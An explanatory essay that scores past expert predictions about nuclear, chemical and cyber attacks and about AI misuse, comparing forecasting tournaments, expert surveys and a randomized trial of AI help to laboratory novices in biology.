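
A decade without an attack doesn't prove the experts wrong. In December 2009, Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a very grim year for the five-year estimates to be valid. But someone who gives an attack a 16% chance expects it not to happen. Lugar put the combined risk of any of the four attacks as high as 70% over ten years. Even if that was exactly right, 3 in 10 such decades would pass without an attack.

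The decade without an attack is still evidence against the 70% figure. A skeptic who put the combined risk at 10% would have given a 90% chance of no attack, compared with 30% under the 70% figure, so the outcome favors the skeptic's estimate by three to one. If the risk had stayed at 70% per decade, the chance of no attack in the 19 years to 2024 would have been only about 10%.

The experts could also have started from a base rate. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in an attack in the six decades since 1945. That doesn't mean the risk was zero, and a rough method called Laplace's rule of succession allows for this by adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record:

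Estimated chance = (hits + 1) / (trials + 2)

With no attacks in 6 decades, the rule gives 1/8, or 12.5%, for the next decade. The experts' median was 20%, but a few very high answers, including four of 100%, raised their average to 29.2%. Their estimate for chemical attacks looks more reasonable. A cult had killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. With one such decade out of the previous three, the rule gives 2/5, or 40%, which is above the experts' average of 30.5%.

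The experts' answers when asked how many more countries would get nuclear weapons are better evidence that they leaned towards alarm. Their median forecasts were 2 within 5 years, 4 within 10 and 6 within 20. All three deadlines have passed, and the only new nuclear power was North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006.

Lugar chose the experts himself and wrote that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll". He also wanted more money for securing weapons, and 79% of the experts thought their own countries spent too little on this. Booker and colleagues found that most later documents repeated the results without his caution. The appendix to their study, by Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), shows that some also misreported the results. One headline reported the 70% risk of any of the four attacks as a 70% chance of "a Nuclear Terrorist Act". A research paper applied the figures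 to attacks on the United States, though the questions covered the whole world.

In December 2008, a commission set up by Congress predicted that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists were more likely than not to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission had worked for six months and conducted more than 250 interviews, according to Government Technology. The WMD Commission (2010) repeated the prediction to President Obama in January 2010 and added that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear.

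The prediction had a deadline and a rough probability, but its threshold for an attack was much lower than most readers would expect from the phrase "weapon of mass destruction." The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports that Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, said the prediction relied on a government estimate under which a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people" would have been enough. Several experts at a counterterrorism conference doubted that the risk was so high, according to ASIS International's *Nuclear Threat* (2009).

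No attack of the kind most readers would have feared took place by the end of 2013. In April 2013, someone mailed letters containing the poison ricin to Obama and a senator, but nobody died. The prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading. The commission could reply that the world did act decisively, and the prediction's wording makes that hard to disprove. But the commission was still issuing the warning in January 2010, so it evidently didn't think the world had done enough by then.

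### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

The security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, and officials have repeated the comparison ever since. In October 2012, Leon Panetta, then the US defense secretary, described a possible "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. He said attackers could derail trains, contaminate water supplies and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country.

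Neither man gave a date, so the timing of their warnings can't be checked. But some of what they feared has happened. In December 2015, hackers cut the electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, which showed that such attacks were possible. In 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate. No known cyberattack has killed people on anything like the scale of Pearl Harbor, where more than 2,400 Americans died.

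Schwartau and Panetta were right that the threat from cyberattacks would grow, but the single sudden blow that their comparison with Pearl Harbor led people to expect has not yet come in more than 30 years. Much of the damage has come from many thefts and extortion attempts, most of them too small to make the news. Someone who waited for the big attack before buying better security might have suffered several of these smaller ones.

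### A bet that events did not settle

Even a precise prediction can end in a dispute. In 2017, the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that bioterror or "bioerror" (an accident, such as the escape of a virus from a laboratory) would cause a million casualties in one event. According to UnHerd, the casualties had to occur within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020.

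By April 2020, when the recorded death toll from COVID-19 was 211,533, Ostertag was already asking in *All We Have Is Each Other* whether the pandemic might settle the bet. It easily passed the threshold, with more than a million recorded deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. But the winner depends on the virus's origin. Rees wins if it escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker wins if it spread naturally from animals. The bet was still undecided when Rees returned to it in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), six months after the window closed. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the virus came from.

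The bet had a threshold, a deadline and a stake, but it depended on a cause that investigators may never establish. Predictions about AI misuse often have the same weakness. If attackers shut down a hospital's computers in 2027, they are unlikely to reveal how much an AI model helped them. If Rees won the bet because of an accident, he still wouldn't have predicted misuse correctly, because misuse is deliberate.

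The wording of the bet had also changed over the years. *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, from Hennessy's View, quotes an earlier version from 2002, in which Rees staked $1,000 that bioterror or bioerror would have "killed a million people" by 2020. The later version was easier for him to win because it referred to "casualties", which can include people who survive.

### Choosing a comparison group

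Warnings about AI misuse resemble the warnings about weapons of mass destruction in some important ways. In both cases, the outcome depends on people who hide their plans, and the experts who give the warning often work on preventing the attack. They may succeed, so some of the warnings that look like false alarms may have been useful. By 2005, the program that Lugar had founded with Senator Sam Nunn had helped to destroy 6,624 nuclear warheads, and nobody knows how many attacks it prevented.

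But AI spreads much more easily than nuclear weapons. Criminals can download an open-weight model, whereas terrorists who want a bomb need material that few countries can make and that those countries guard closely. AI also changes faster. Nuclear weapons were much the same in 2015 as in 2005, so a quiet decade was some evidence about the next one. A quiet 2025 is weaker evidence about 2027, because the models available to criminals will be much better.

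Driverless cars are a poor comparison for some kinds of misuse. A car has to get almost every journey right, but a fraudster who sends 10,000 messages can make money if 10 people reply. AI can therefore be useful for fraud long before it is reliable. Making a biological weapon is more like driving, because it takes many steps and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result.

The warnings in this section are also famous, and people tend to remember spectacular false alarms. A different US commission, led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned in 1999 that Americans would probably die on American soil, possibly in large numbers. Two years later, the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. A complete list of misuse warnings would include more correct ones than this section does, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

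Suppose a laboratory executive predicts that within two years, terrorists will use an AI model to make a biological weapon that kills at least 100 people. The base rate could be almost anything:

| Comparison group | Record | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Military forecasts about information technology (Kott and Perconti) | Average mark of 0.87 | 87% |
| Year-ahead AI forecasts (State of AI Report) | 33 of 69 | 48% |
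| Musk's promises about driverless cars | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Predictions that an attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not (Lugar's combined figure and the 2008 commission) | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Two-year periods in the past 50 years in which terrorists killed 100 people with a biological weapon | 0 of 25 | 4% |

The last three estimates use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record. With only two or four trials, these additions matter more than the real record, so the 17% and 25% mean very little. They may also be too low, because the two predictions about weapons of mass destruction covered overlapping years and Musk's four promises all concerned the same technology.

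The 4% is the best starting point because it is based on how often the event the executive predicted has happened. It should probably be higher, since today's AI models didn't exist in any of those 25 periods, but raising it to 48% would take strong evidence. The technology forecasts are more relevant to the first part of the executive's claim, that a model will be able to help make such a weapon. Someone could reasonably give that part an 80% chance and the deaths a 5% chance.

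The 4% would be useless for judging a prediction that AI-written scam messages will be more common next year. Scams happen every day, so the best base rate is how fast they have been growing.

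## How forecasting tournaments did on AI

In forecasting tournaments, many people assign probabilities to the same questions, which avoids the problems that made the State of AI Report's 48% hit rate hard to interpret.

### How a tournament works

The organizers write a set of questions, each with a deadline and a source that will settle it. Forecasters enter a probability for each question and can update it later. Once the answers are known, the organizers calculate each forecaster's Brier score, often averaging over every day that a question was open, so being right early improves the score. They can also pool the forecasts into one, for example by taking the median.

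In a hypothetical tournament, three forecasters estimate the probability that a country's banks will report more than £500 million in losses to voice-cloning scams this year. In January, they say 20%, 40% and 90%. At the end of June, the banks report £300 million so far, and the forecasts change to 60%, 70% and 90%. The final figure is £620 million. Averaged over the year, the forecasters' Brier scores (squared errors, so lower is better) are 0.40, 0.225 and 0.01, and the median forecast (40%, then 70%) scores 0.225. The third forecaster did best, but she would have scored 0.81 if losses had stayed under £500 million. Over a hundred questions, few people beat the pooled forecast, because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate.

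The method owes its reputation to the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a competition to forecast world events. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters smashed all accuracy records in their first-ever competition*, the project beat the control group by more than 50%, and IARPA kept it as the only team for the last two years. The project identified its most accurate forecasters, and Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann note that researchers classify the top 2% as superforecasters. Good Judgment now sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this account, but academic papers also document the result.

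Admirers often say that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified files. This is weaker evidence against trusting insiders than it seems, because the comparison was between a carefully pooled group of forecasts and the analysts' prediction market. The gap may have more to do with the pooling than with the value of classified information.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

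The best-known tournament to cover AI ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

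By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists four AI results that surprised both groups. Three are scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is AI's gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

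| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58, so the experts were clearly less wrong. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Comparing either group with that baseline is a little harsh, because all four questions depended on how fast AI improved, and anyone who misjudged that would get all of them wrong.

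Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Questions about climate technology help explain why the experts were not ahead overall. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

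In both AI and climate technology, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did. The specialists were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in the technology they work on. If so, the AI experts did better partly because AI did progress quickly.

The institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that continues the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, although they easily beat educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. When an unlikely event doesn't happen, a careful forecaster who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.0025, while the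 "no change" rule scores a perfect 0.

But the "no change" rule can never predict a tipping point. Its good record shows that sudden changes were uncommon among these 38 questions, which is no reason to ignore a warning of one. The trend rule is a harder benchmark for insiders to beat, since it can predict without any inside information that scams will keep increasing.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats five in six of the others. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than predicting no change, and no evidence that it was more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Taking the median helps when people err in different directions, so it could not correct the forecasts of AI progress, where most people erred in the same direction.

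The institute checked whether accurate short-term forecasters were more or less worried about human extinction by 2100, hoping to learn whose views on extinction to trust. The correlations were all close to zero. The tournament could have missed a weak link, because it had only 38 questions and it takes about 100 to identify good forecasters reliably. But on this evidence, an executive's correct prediction of next year's test scores does not show that we should believe their estimate of the risk of a catastrophe.

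### Earlier and later contests on AI progress

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a recent warning that they might underestimate progress on MATH. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest with prize money on four AI benchmarks. Contest participants expected the best MATH score to reach about 13% by the end of June 2022, but it reached about 50%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, though they overestimated progress on making image recognition resist deliberate attempts to fool it. Steinhardt published these results in July 2022, when the tournament still had months to run.

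A set of questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 had a similar outcome. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They were surprised by how much the models improved given the resources that went into them, rather than simply being pessimistic about AI.

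Forecasters did better in the AI Digest's survey for 2025, which drew 421 respondents between November 2024 and January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe the questions, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. These include the nearest thing to misuse questions in any of the scored contests:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
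|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to "medium" | 60% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high" | 30% likely | Yes |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
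| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The two largest errors about dangerous abilities were both underestimates. On Cybench, some respondents expected companies to withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny. Laboratory staff would have had an advantage because they know what their company intends to publish. On biological and similar weapons, many respondents correctly doubted that a model would help experts invent a new kind of threat. But they also wrongly doubted that a model would give meaningful help to people with only basic training, which was the other way to reach the "high" rating.

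Even these questions were hard to settle. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025 and dropped persuasion as a category, so the persuasion question had no answer. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the weapons question too, but the final scoring counted it as a yes. A misuse question that depends on a company's own ratings can change meaning when the company changes its policy.

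Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For each of the five technical benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, compared with 36% when American finance chiefs forecast the stock market. For AI companies' revenue, only 58% did. Respondents underestimated how fast that revenue would grow, even though most of them worked or studied in AI and half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030.

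Forecasters who do well one year can still be wrong the next. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, came third in the survey, though she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. In January 2026, she predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. By early March, she reports in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), that forecast already looked clearly too low.

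### Do people inside AI companies forecast differently?

None of these contests has published scores for AI company employees as a group. In the AI Digest survey, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, came 41st of 413, and two colleagues came 10th and 16th, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The three did particularly well at predicting the rise in hacking scores. They are among the best-known believers in rapid AI progress, and they chose to publish their names, so they aren't a representative sample of industry staff.

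The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes a larger group of insiders. The Forecasting Research Institute has used it to survey AI experts, superforecasters and the public roughly monthly since mid-2025. The second round had 277 experts, 57 of whom worked in industry, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry professionals and those of other experts. However, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) shows that the experts as a whole expected much slower change than AI company leaders have publicly warned of.

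If ordinary industry staff agree with academics, the bold predictions that reach the news probably come from an unusual group of insiders, who could still be right. Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about AI progress over the past 18 months. He found that AI experts underestimated it, and that superforecasters and the public underestimated it even more. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months happened within six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction about 90% of Anthropic's code seems to fit this pattern.

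Todd's comparison is the most favorable evidence for insiders in this section, but the leaders never answered a fixed list of questions, so the result depends on which of their statements he chose. It also mainly covers predictions about AI capability, where a laboratory's leaders should have their greatest advantage, rather than misuse.

LEAP appears not to have published an accuracy score yet, but early signs suggest its panel was also too cautious. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

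### LEAP's questions about harm

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about harm directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts of the cybercrime losses that victims will report to the FBI. The losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, a growth rate of about 27% a year. The last column below continues that trend:

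| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid | Trend from 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

By 2031, the trend is well above even what the experts forecast if AI progresses rapidly. Three years of growth is weak evidence for the next six, and the trend has to slow eventually. But individual forecasters failed to beat simple trends in the 2022 tournament, so the experts would need a good reason to expect a slowdown in that scenario.

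The 2026 figure should provide one of the first scores for an AI panel's forecast of harm. It won't show how much of the harm came from AI, because the FBI's total includes all cyber-enabled crime and can rise when more victims come forward.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put it at 62% by 2050 and gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031. The chance of misuse on this scale must be lower, because the estimate includes accidents, and panelists mentioned errors in critical infrastructure more often than deliberate weaponization.

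### Surveys that nobody scores

A survey released in July 2026 produced much more alarming estimates. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*. They gave a 21% chance for the category that covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

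The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". Axios opened its article with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", though a cyberattack that killed nobody but caused over $100 billion in losses would also qualify. The first two thresholds are precise enough to check in 2030, but the third is so vague that someone could argue almost any bad outcome met it.

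The answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would make at least one catastrophe by 2030 about 85% likely. But the risks overlap heavily, since one cyberattack could fall under several headings, so the experts may have thought the overall chance was far lower. The organizers of a tournament could have asked them for that overall chance and let them revise their answers after seeing what they implied together.

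LEAP's 15% makes the survey's 21% look high. LEAP counted every kind of AI-driven event, including accidents, and set a threshold of only 50 deaths, yet its figure is lower than the survey's for a single category. The intangible impacts might explain some of the gap, as might the different people on the two panels. Some of it may also come from the method, because people who answer a survey once and are never scored face no penalty for exaggerating. Lugar's experts answered a similar survey in 2005, and the attacks they feared did not happen.

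Reports on scored panels can still mislead readers. In one LEAP question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would later say that each of several scenarios best matched reality. The report at first presented these predictions as the probabilities of the scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after a reader objected.

### Why rare harms are hard to score

Most of the AI questions resolved so far are about capability. The AI Digest's risk questions were about how OpenAI would rate its models, and the revenue questions don't separate honest customers from dishonest ones. None of the questions measured attacks or victims. The tournaments therefore give some reason to take insiders seriously about what models will soon be able to do, but almost no evidence about whether criminals will use those abilities.

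For the worst harms, more tournaments won't help much. If one forecaster gives a catastrophic attack a 1% chance each year and another gives it 3%, each year without an attack favors the first by a factor of 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. It would take 54 such years to favor the first forecaster by three to one, and AI would have changed greatly by then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, identify this slow feedback as a reason why ordinary tournaments are badly suited to extreme risks. They add that short-term events that can stand in for the long-term ones are hard to find. Researchers have still asked specialists about rare harms, as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* did for epidemics.

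Forecasts that are well calibrated on ordinary questions may be less so on important ones. A study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

Fraud and routine hacking are much better subjects, because they happen often enough for forecasts to be checked every few months. Forecasts of them are also getting cheaper as AI systems improve. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, though its human forecasts dated from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that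 ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems in a contest that summer, but by a margin that could easily be luck.

A risk assessor who hears an insider predict a surge in bank fraud can get a second forecast from an AI system within minutes. It is less clear how well AI systems answer conditional questions, such as how much fraud would rise if a particular model became free to download. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the problems that researchers still have to work on.

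## Predictions about AI and biological weapons

Companies and researchers keep testing what AI models know about biology, so insiders' predictions about that knowledge are fairly easy to check. Biological attacks are so rare that we can say much less about how reliable predictions of harm are.

### What the insiders predicted

In July 2023, Dario Amodei warned a US Senate subcommittee that AI could soon help people make biological weapons. He wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) that Anthropic had spent six months studying the danger with biosecurity experts. They looked at steps that require specialist knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that the models expected in two to three years would "fill in all the missing pieces" if nobody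 put appropriate safeguards in place.

This prediction is about capability, and its deadline falls between July 2025 and July 2026. It is hard to score because "substantial risk" could mean 10% or 60%. Amodei also put it more strongly aloud than in writing. He wrote that AI could give more people the technical capability for a large attack, but he spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", which a senator could easily have taken as a prediction that the attacks would happen. The spoken sentence, as quoted by Fox News and in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, also omits the condition about safeguards.

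In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected "upcoming AI models" to reach the "High" level on its scale of biological capability. A model at that level could be of real help to novices who have only "basic relevant training" and want to produce a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach that level, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025). Neither statement included a date by which this would happen.

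By OpenAI's own judgment, the prediction came true within a month. In July 2025, the company released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way. It has also treated later models as High, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5, according to its safety report on the latter. Anthropic had already activated extra precautions when it released Claude 4 in May 2025, because the model might help to spread biological and nuclear threats, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, though it hadn't established that it was.

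These declarations are weaker evidence than an outside test would be, because OpenAI both predicted that its models would cross a threshold and decided that they had. But a High rating requires the company to add safeguards and can delay a release, so it has a commercial reason not to give one lightly. OpenAI also admitted that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" and can't definitively predict real-world misuse.

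The warnings from 2026 are mostly vaguer. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that almost every AI leader it asked in private named a deadly, fast-spreading pathogen as their greatest worry, but added, "This isn't a likely scenario." A month earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman and Meta's Alexandr Wang, had signed an open letter warning of AI-derived bioweapons. In September, according to Chivers's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher pointed out that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". That is a reason for concern, but it isn't tied to a date and would have been just as true in 2025. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says only that AI agents "may reduce the expertise required"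 to use specialized biological software.

| Prediction | Deadline | Stage | Mark in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023: without safeguards, models may fill in all the missing steps | July 2025 to July 2026 | Capability | Hit on written tests, unsettled in the laboratory |
| OpenAI, June 2025: coming models will reach "High" | None | Capability | Hit, by OpenAI's own judgment |
| AI chiefs' open letter, June 2026: risk of AI-derived bioweapons | None | Use or harm | Too vague to score |
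| Hassabis, July 2026: uncontrolled open-source models could pose far graver biological threats | January 2028 | Access | Not yet due |

Amodei was right about the direction. Unlike the commission that warned Congress in 2008, he didn't predict that an attack would happen, so the absence of one doesn't count against him.

Judging by the July article, the 21% from the survey of 272 researchers seems to be for a scenario in which nobody takes precautions. The researchers gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm by 2030 if people try to reduce the risk.

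### What outside experts expected

Most specialists outside the AI companies expected slower progress than Amodei did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

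The researchers then asked how that estimate would change if AI reached various milestones. One milestone was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. In that case, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the original estimate.

Most of those surveyed didn't expect AI to reach this milestone until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey and 21 months after Amodei's testimony. According to METR (2026), o3 beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. Amodei hadn't mentioned any particular test, but he had judged the pace of progress better than most of the experts.

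Scores have kept rising since then. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on longer tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In one demonstration, a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully.

The experts' earlier answers implied that o3's result would raise their estimate of the risk to about 1.5%, but there is some evidence that it didn't. Later in 2025, the institute asked a new panel of 77 people almost the same question about 2028, and their median was again 0.3%. Superforecasters made up a larger share of the new panel, but that explains little, because the generalists in the first survey had given much the same answers as the experts. Some panelists may not have heard about o3, or may have assumed that safeguards would work. When people have to imagine a frightening milestone, they may also overstate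 how much it will matter.

The experts' estimates imply that safeguards could remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a dangerous virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* calls this reduction the more encouraging finding. It also shows how much the risk depends on the condition that Amodei included in his written testimony.

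### The Active Site trial

A model can do very well on a virology test and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, measured how much models helped such novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the experiment, the largest of its kind.

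The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no language models. The 77 in the other could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work out for themselves how to do a series of tasks. The tasks used low-risk materials but required skills needed to build a virus. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

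The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people who had language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet alone (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but almost everyone had expected the models to help much more.

We know this because researchers collected forecasts before the results were in. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The last column below divides the second figure by the first:

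| Median forecast of the success rate | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to both success rates, biosecurity experts were in the middle, and virologists were furthest off. The virologists knew the work best but may have forgotten how hard it was when they started.

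The virologists did better at predicting how much the models would help. They expected novices with models to succeed about 1.3 times as often as novices without them, which was closer to the result than the superforecasters' estimate of twice as often. The virologists' main error was therefore overestimating how often novices would succeed, with or without AI.

The ranking of the three groups is also uncertain. With only 17 virologists, a few unusual answers could move the median a long way, and none of the differences Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasts to see how much the ranking depended on who answered, the same order appeared in more than 75% of the samples. All the forecasts also concerned a single experiment.

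Three months later, 65 of the forecasters, who now knew the trial's result, again estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. To count, the outbreak had to cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

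This is a sensible reaction to one trial. The forecasters had overestimated what novices could do with AI, but an outbreak also depends on whether anyone wants to cause one, whether the police stop them, and how often laboratories have accidents, none of which the trial measured.

### How much help the trial could have missed

The researchers had planned for many more successes. With so few, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if they tripled them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

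The trial is much stronger evidence against the forecasts. If 27% of novices with models could complete the tasks, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. Even if the superforecasters' 16% were right, the chance would be only about 0.4%.

Other results suggest that the models helped modestly. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the largest gap was 69% against 55%. Its members also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, so the estimate is tentative.

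A fairly small increase in attackers' abilities could still matter. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to convert test results into an estimate of risk. He supposed that AI made an extra 10% of science graduates able to produce a dangerous virus and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Eleven reviewers gave broadly similar but very uncertain estimates.

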